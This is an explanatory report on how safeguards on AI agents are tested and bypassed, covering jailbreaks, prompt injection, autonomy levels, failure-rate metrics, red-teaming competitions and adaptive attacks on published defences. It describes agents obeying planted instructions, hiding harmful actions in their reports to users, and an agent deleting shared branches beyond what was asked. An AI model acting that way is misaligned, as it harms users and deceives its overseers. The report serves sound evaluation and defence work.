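# Testing how easily safeguards on AI agents can be bypassed, and using the results to set levels of autonomy

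## Agents, safeguards and levels of autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Agents now run commands on a computer, edit files, browse the web and operate online services, sometimes for hours with little supervision. Developers add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop harmful outputs or actions. A bypass occurs when a harmful output or action gets past the safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it. Testers measure how often bypasses happen, and developers, companies and individual users use the results to help decide how much an agent may do before a person has to check its work.

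The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses independence from the user. Anthropic's definition stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The working definition above is compatible with both.

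### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, runs. The software around the model, known as the harness, adds the user's request to a set of standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which may be an answer or a question.

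A model on its own only produces text, and nothing happens on the computer until the harness acts on that text, so the harness is a natural place for a check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness enforces the permission rules. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The loop also has a built-in weakness, because whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model works from next. A stranger's web page can therefore end up in the same text as the user's request.

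### Layers of safeguard

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model by teaching it to recognise malicious requests and decline them. Most attack research has targeted this safeguard, according to *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025). (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) Developers can also place filters outside the model to scan text on its way in or out. For an agent, the incoming text includes tool results as well as the user's messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans files and web pages before the agent sees them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of it.

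A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a command can reach. An approval step holds an action until either a person or a permission checker agrees to it. A permission checker is a model that decides in the user's place. Approval determines whether an action runs, while the sandbox limits what it can affect once it is running, a distinction that Anthropic's *Permission modes* draws for Claude Code. Sandboxes are safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

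Wang and colleagues point out that stacking safeguards may add no protection if they catch and miss the same harms, as a model's own refusals and an external filter might. They recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in the deployed combination, since a strong one can hide a weak one. They also distinguish the model from the product built on it and from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff and users. A model that is safe in a chat window can become dangerous once a developer connects it to a payment service or lets it execute code.

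### Three routes to a bypass

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is the attacker, and the person harmed is usually someone else.

In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and may be the victim. A third party hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Tools give attackers considerably more ways to do this, because hostile text can arrive through images, code or the output of another program. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can safely save a sensitive image and can safely send emails, but should not email that image to certain people.

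Overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, requires no attacker and typically happens while the agent is trying to finish the job. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of such cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Programmers keep some branches, which are separate lines of work within a code project, on their own machines and others on a server shared by the team. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a delete command, which was irreversible. The request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

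Suppose that one of the matching branches held a colleague's unfinished work. Refusal training is not meant to block an ordinary request like tidying up, and a filter looking for planted instructions would have found none. A sandbox that cut off the server would have saved the branch, but it would also have prevented the agent from uploading finished work. The remaining safeguard, the approval step, helps only if the approver realises that the branches are shared. The important factor is the blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistaken action would spread and how hard it would be to undo. Deleting a private branch inconveniences one person, who probably knows what was in it, but the same command aimed at the server can destroy work belonging to people who never took part in the conversation.

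Anthropic's classification lists four causes of dangerous actions: an overeager agent that takes more initiative than the user would approve, an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. All except prompt injection can produce overreach as defined here. The branch deletion could be overeagerness or a mistake (the agent may have thought the shared branches were the user's), and the command looks identical either way. The cause hardly matters for a check placed just before the action, since blocking the command works in every case, but it matters a great deal when designing tests. A test made up entirely of attacks would not include the request to clean up old branches, so an agent could pass it perfectly and still delete the colleague's work.

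### Autonomy as a choice

The damage any of these routes can do depends partly on how much the agent is allowed to do without asking. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up more control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shares much of this concern but treats autonomy as something the developer sets. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and separates this from capability. On this view, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and developers need not loosen the controls just because a model improves.

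Feng and colleagues describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked, and carries out nothing of its own accord.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work. The user can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its part at any moment.
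- **Consultant.** The agent plans and executes, and stops to ask for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed alone: it needs a password, it has hit a failure, or a consequential action requires a signature.
- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. No other control exists.

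Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are work so complex that a person's interventions would make it worse, and closed environments where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. At the approver level, users who approve many requests may start to rubber-stamp them, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. An agent that mistook the shared branches for the user's own would have had no reason to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

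The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a coarser scale with roots in aviation research. Its four degrees depend on how much humans are involved in turning a system's output into action (OECD, 2021). With no action autonomy, the system only makes recommendations. With low autonomy it acts if a human agrees, with medium autonomy it acts unless a human vetoes, and with high autonomy it acts without human involvement. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the OECD repeated the four degrees in a February 2026 working paper on agents.

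The scales measure different things, so the same agent can rate low on one and high on the other. The OECD's degrees fit a single action, while the five roles describe how user and agent divide a whole job. An agent that plans an entire task by itself but asks before every command has low autonomy by the OECD's definition, yet its user is closest to an approver, the fourth of five levels.

Coding products offer this choice as a setting called a permission mode. The table roughly matches Claude Code's main modes to both scales, though neither scale was designed with these modes in mind.

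| Permission mode | What runs without asking the user | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Nearest OECD degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploring; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan | Consultant | Low |
| Manual | Little beyond reading; most edits, commands and network access need approval | Approver, at almost every step | Low |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands inside the working folder | Approver | High for those edits, low for most other actions |
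| Auto | Most actions that a permission checker allows | Between approver and observer | High, with a model in the human's place |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Observer | High |

Auto mode fits least well because its permission checker is an AI. The OECD's degrees refer only to humans. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, but they define the user as whoever made the original request, and the permission checker did not make it. Medium autonomy is missing from the table because no mode has the agent announce an action and then wait for a veto, although a person who watches the screen and interrupts comes close. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes with Claude Code's auto and bypass modes.

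Several parties choose the mode, so the same model can run under quite different supervision from one office to another. Anthropic sets the starting mode, and in August 2026 it began changing Claude Code's from manual to auto. An organisation's administrators can disable auto mode, and users can switch modes mid-session. According to Anthropic, sessions still start in manual mode where an organisation has applied the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, unless someone has chosen otherwise.

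### Three rates

Anyone choosing a level needs to know how often the safeguards fail, and the tests in this field mostly report one of three rates:

attack success rate = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ attacks attempted

miss rate = harmful actions allowed ÷ all actions that should have been blocked

false-block rate = acceptable actions blocked ÷ all acceptable actions

Many papers call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-block rate the false-positive rate.

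Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week. Twenty of them, including the branch deletion, should be blocked, and the other 980 are acceptable. A permission checker blocks 17 of the 20 but also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable actions. Its miss rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, and its false-block rate is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%. Separately, testers attempt 200 prompt injections against the same agent and six succeed, so the attack success rate is 3%.

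How well the checker appears to perform depends on the denominator. The three harmful actions it missed are 15% of the 20 harmful actions, but only 0.3% of all 1,000 actions. Its false-block rate is only 5%, yet 49 of its 66 blocks fell on legitimate work, because acceptable actions are so much more common than harmful ones. The miss rate here measures the checker alone, whereas the attack success rate measures the whole system, because an injection fails if any layer stops it or if the model ignores the planted text.

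If the checker were replaced with a rule that blocks everything, it would miss none of the 20 harmful actions, so the miss rate and the attack success rate would both be zero. But it would also block all 980 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of 100%, and the agent would never complete a task. A rule that allows everything would have a miss rate of 100% and a false-block rate of zero. A low miss rate is therefore little evidence that a checker is useful unless the false-block rate is also known.

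Real checkers fall between these extremes, and improving one rate often worsens the other. Anthropic tested its permission checker with only a fast first stage, then with a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. Adding the second stage cut the false-block rate on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on a small set of 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

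Both rates also depend on someone's judgement about which actions should have been blocked. That judgement is easy for a command that sends passwords to a stranger, but for the branches it depends on what the user meant by "clean up". A labeller who thinks the request covered the server will count a blocked deletion as a false block, and one who thinks it did not will count an allowed deletion as a miss.

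## Capability scores and failure rates measured side by side

Benchmarks today measure capability almost exclusively, as Princeton University researchers told NIST, the American standards agency. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, usually by counting the tasks it completes. A failure-mode evaluation tests how a system goes wrong, how often and how badly. Both can use the same tasks and even the same recordings. But a completion rate leaves out most of what someone would want to know before letting an agent work alone. For example, an agent that gives up on cleaning up old code branches and an agent that deletes a colleague's work each count as one failed task.

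A completion rate also doesn't measure how an agent carries out a task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, inspected agents' logs and found that some agents had misused credit cards while booking flights.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. The first always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both have a success rate of 80%, but a company could give the first agent the eight tasks it always solves and keep the other two for its staff. It could not divide the work that way with the second agent, which might fail at any of the ten.

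Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score for outcome consistency. In its corrected form it is:

outcome consistency = the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. For the first agent, eight tasks give (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and two give (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its consistency is 1. For the second agent, every task gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so its consistency is 0.36.

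The correction matters to anyone comparing versions of the study. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula overstated the spread between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero. The new formula has a milder bias when runs are few. With the study's five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would solve about a third of the tasks in all five runs by luck.

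An agent can be highly consistent and still fail most of its tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of test tasks, lists one agent that solves 12.9% of the tasks and another that solves 79.2%. Both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, the weaker one because it consistently fails.

### Twelve metrics on two benchmarks

Rabanser's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies on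 public websites, because an agent that looks up an answer gets the same credit as one that works it out.

The twelve metrics fall into four groups, which the team took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those fields assess how often a part fails separately from how much damage the failure does.

**Consistency** has four metrics: whether the agent gets the same result on each run, uses the same mix of actions, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time, money and computing. Agents repeated the mix of actions much better than the order. The order can matter even when the result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking stock and sometimes after, an interruption halfway through will leave different problems to fix each time. Consistency improved little over the 24 months, and smaller models were often at least as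 consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

**Robustness** is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The team made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed data formats (such as from 24-hour to 12-hour times), and reworded each task five ways. Most models coped so well with faults and new formats that these two metrics had little room to improve. Rewording caused more trouble, and the newest models showed modest gains. The paraphrases all kept the original meaning, so the test does not cover requests that are vague to begin with, like "clean up old branches". UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of unclear instructions, covers those requests.

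**Predictability** depends on the agent's own estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is to have got a task right. Calibration compares these estimates with results. A well-calibrated agent solves about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the chance that a solved task received a higher rating than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is one minus the average squared gap between estimate and result.

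Calibration improved noticeably over the period. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. This is a serious problem for setting autonomy levels, because an agent's confidence can correctly reflect that it fails one task in five without indicating which tasks it will fail. At Feng and colleagues' approver level, an agent with poor discrimination will often continue when it should have asked the user.

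Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of its rules. Harm severity measures how bad the violations were, with higher scores meaning milder ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how unevenly capability scores and failure rates can change from one OpenAI model to another.

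| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (tasks solved) | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm severity | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points while compliance fell slightly, a drop too small to mean much with only 26 tasks. Some of the gains may come from a reasoning setting, since the study lists a separate "medium" version of GPT-5.2.

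GPT-5.5 looks much less dependable on open-ended work than on customer service tasks. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, its consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, and its overall reliability is 0.89 and 0.79 respectively. The team also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. A company that tested an agent on refunds would have weak grounds for letting it do research unsupervised.

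### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare but severe failure, as their scores for GPT-5.5 show.

A separate model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's log and grades each violation, and the grade determines a weight: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Only the worst violation in a task counts. Harm severity is one minus the average of these weights, taken over the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. The two safety metrics then combine into a measure of risk:

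risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench this is 0.064 × 0.60, or about 0.04, which gives a safety score of 0.96. Including that score in the average would raise the model's overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. But its harm severity score of 0.40 means that when the model broke a rule, its worst violation had an average weight of 0.6, slightly above medium. An airline would care whether that meant a small overcharge or disclosing a stranger's booking details. The grades depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the team lists as a limitation.

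The study also excludes attacks. Its altered conditions represent ordinary variation and accidental faults. One τ-bench rule covers a customer who pleads, threatens or falsely claims authority, but nobody designed inputs to defeat a particular agent. Good scores on all twelve metrics therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed. If a phrasing that makes an agent fail turns up by chance in one of every 10,000 customer requests, it is a minor problem, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

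### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 stronger models released since that study, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. They used questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered single questions without tools, so the study tested models rather than agents.

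The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains one original question and three close variants that change, for instance, a name or a layout. Kelly's team ran every question six times on each model. They report the usual single-try accuracy and a much stricter figure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires every answer to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences on a single try become much larger on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

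Repeated attempts alone explain some of that decline. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, it would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The leading models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six runs, and half from questions it answered inconsistently. Real models therefore fall somewhere between the two imaginary agents that score 80%.

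Clustered errors would help a deployer who could predict where they would fall, but Kelly and colleagues give some reason to doubt that deployers can. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the nearly identical ones, and among the top 12 models, most of the question families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. The first imaginary agent is easy to supervise only if someone can describe the two tasks it fails, but these models solved some questions while failing others that look almost the same.

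These rates do not carry over to everyday use. The team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. People given one attempt at the original questions in the final set answered 91% correctly. The exam measures how often a model errs but not how much damage an error would do, since mistakes such as miscounting mugs are harmless.

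### Whether more capable agents fail less

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, and its capability score is a good enough guide to failure when it solves all or nearly all tasks. An agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent. Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This mean can never be lower than the same expression calculated from the agent's average success rate, so an agent that solves 99% of tasks must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96.

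Kelly's results also support the objection. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the strict measure, except for two swaps between adjacent models. Consistency can also rise fast from one version to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

Princeton University's tracker allows a broader test because it lists accuracy and other scores for each of the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and several of these scores, calculated from the tracker's rounded figures. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

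| Score | Correlation with accuracy, 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Harm severity | 0.28 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |

The top line appears to support the objection strongly, partly because of how the score is calculated. On the tracker, the predictability score equals the Brier score for every agent. For an agent that always reports 100% confidence, the Brier score is its accuracy, so an overconfident agent becomes more "predictable" just by solving more tasks. Without predictability, the correlation between accuracy and the rest of the reliability score drops to about 0.55.

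More accurate agents broke fewer rules, and the correlation is just as strong without the weakest agent, which had by far the worst compliance record. Accuracy is much more weakly correlated with how severe the violations were and with whether an agent can handle a reworded request. With only 15 agents, chance could produce a correlation below about 0.5, so the last three rows of the table are consistent with no relation.

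Accuracy is strongly linked with compliance and is a reasonable guide to which generation of agents will behave better. It gives little help in deciding which of the leading agents a company can leave unsupervised. Three agents on the tracker scored 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0% for accuracy, but they broke a rule in about 6%, 3% and 1% of tasks respectively.

People disagree about how accurate an agent must be before the way it fails stops mattering. In *New Paper*, a post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the figure at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where the stakes are high. An agent given 1,000 tasks a week would fail about ten times a week at 99% accuracy, once a week at 99.9%, and once in roughly two years at 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach such figures, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to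 be as hard as the one before. They also admit that a straight line through their own data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The faster gains among Kelly's newer models are a reason to treat their doubt as tentative, although those gains are on single questions and not on long tasks with tools.

The required figure also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output before using it, but unacceptable when it works without that review.

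### What developers publish about failures

Deployers need a source for separate measurements of failure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers ran no tests of their own but used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies offered substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

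Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Reports on the underlying model are more common, but they cannot replace a test of the agent, given the distinction Wang and colleagues draw between model and product. Only three agents had documented outside testing.

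The University of Cambridge's announcement of the findings, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, contrasts the lack of safety information with the plentiful data that developers share about what their agents can do. The survey's own counts show a narrower gap. Developers published capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety test results for at most five, so most agents had neither.

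Disclosure was also limited for the agents with the most freedom. Browser agents mostly ran at the approver and observer levels on the scale from Feng and colleagues, yet 60% of their safety fields were empty. The share was 66% for platforms on which businesses build their own agents and 44% for chat products. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds by itself once a user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for it.

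An empty field means the team found nothing public, and the company may well run tests it doesn't publish. The survey describes what was public as of 31 December 2025, according to Staufer, Feng and colleagues in *Further Details*, and some developers may have published more since. In mid-2026, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest.

When a business builds an agent on someone else's platform, the platform's developer cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Several platforms also leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. Rabanser and colleagues advise deployers to build evaluations from their own tasks and data, which is the only way to get a failure rate for many of these products.

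## Attack tests: fixed sets, public competitions and adaptive attackers

The Princeton study left out deliberate attacks. The result of an attack test depends on the attacker as well as the agent. If 1% of attacks succeed, the safeguards may be strong or the attacks may be weak. To interpret an attack success rate, readers therefore need to know who made the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and what they knew about the system.

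Testers use three main designs. A fixed set is a list of attacks that testers run unchanged against every system. A public competition pays many people to find new attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and revises the attack until it gets through.

Suppose a stranger wants a coding agent to delete a team's shared branches, and can plant text in a file the agent will read. A fixed set would contain a few versions of that text, written before the test. In a competition, hundreds of people would write their own versions and quickly see which ones worked. An adaptive attacker would learn that a permission checker reviews the agent's commands, and rewrite the text until the checker allowed the deletion.

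A fixed set is easy to run again, and its scores are comparable across models because each model faces the same attacks. But it becomes less useful over time, as developers learn what kinds of attack it contains and train their models to resist them. A competition brings in more ideas than a single team would have, though nobody can repeat it exactly and its attack success rates depend on who took part. An adaptive attack gives the best idea of what a determined attacker could do, but it takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different attack. Many tests combine these designs. For example, competition organisers often turn the winning attacks into a fixed set.

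### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran this competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that over 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800.

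Each model ran an agent in 44 simulated jobs, with mock tools and written rules. An attack succeeded if it got the agent to break a particular rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled first, and experts from the British and American government institutes could review appeals.

Participants could type an attack to the agent as its user or hide instructions in content the agent would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden instructions in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. One likely reason for the gap is that refusal training had concentrated on what users type. The average over both routes was 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successful attacks by the 1.8 million attempts gives a much lower rate, about 3.4%, at least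 partly because the published rates count user sessions, not single attempts.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks as a fixed set against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries, most models came close to 100%, and by 100 queries nearly all of them had failed in most scenarios. Repeated tries raise the chance of at least one success even when each try is unlikely to work. These attacks had all worked at least once before, so the rates apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks rather than a beginner.

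More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant but hardly helped o3-mini.

### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

Gray Swan's next large competition on agents tested only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The 13 models, mostly from 2025, worked in 41 scenarios that covered coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using tools such as email or a shop's ordering system.

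An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user hid what had happened. A program checked the action from the agent's tool calls, and a judging model scored how well the message hid it from 0 to 10. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. Seven scenarios checked only the action and two checked only the message.

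By this definition, attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures are lower than the rate of harmful actions because success also depends on the agent's message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its message met the conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's message met them in only about 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Losing a file harms the user even if the agent reports it, although an honest message gives the user a chance to limit the damage.

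These rates also shouldn't be compared with those of the 2025 challenge to measure progress. The scenarios and the definition of success were different, and Dziemian and colleagues calculated success rates per attempt instead of per session. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted.

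The link between capability and resistance was weak again. Dziemian's team compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The developer's training methods seem to affect resistance more than general ability does.

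The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off by the end of the competition. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but a longer competition might well have raised that number.

The team also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Some attacks also failed when the team reran them on the model they had originally beaten.

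Many successful attacks may exploit the same weakness. The organisers removed exact copies but kept near-copies. One person submitted a group of 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Collecting more similar attacks may even be harmful. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

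The competition made attacks easier in some respects. Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made them easier targets. However, attackers had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. Dziemian's team treats the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

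Gray Swan reopened its contest for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Competitions mostly test models as their developers supply them. Researchers have also proposed many defences that a company can add, usually reporting low attack success rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

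The team used three kinds of automated attack. In each, a program proposes text, scores how close it came to succeeding, and uses the best attempts to write the next round. For each defence, the team chose the method they expected to work best. They assumed the attacker knew the defence's design and had plenty of computing power, which is a standard assumption in computer security. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

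| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
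| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | Up to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting gives the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive testing. This defence marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. It was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's own attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, another defence, rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Each defence stayed the same, so the increases came from the change in attacks.

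Filters failed partly because many successful attacks read like ordinary office messages. A stricter filter would have caught more of them but also blocked more legitimate text. The attacker also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using because they need few resources to stop unsophisticated attacks.

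Keeping a defense's design secret gave limited protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls, and it assumes the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when written without that knowledge and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design.

On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore withstand an automated attack and still fail when enough people try. Because the comparison is between a group and a single program, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

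The figures in the table do not rank the defences, because Nasr's team used different tasks for different defences. They also do not show that every possible defence will fail. The team argues that a test can prove a defence broken but never prove it sound, so the most useful evidence for a defence is that skilled people tried hard to break it and failed. A near-zero success rate for known attacks is much weaker evidence, particularly when the developer used similar attacks to build the defence.

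### How the results changed by mid-2026

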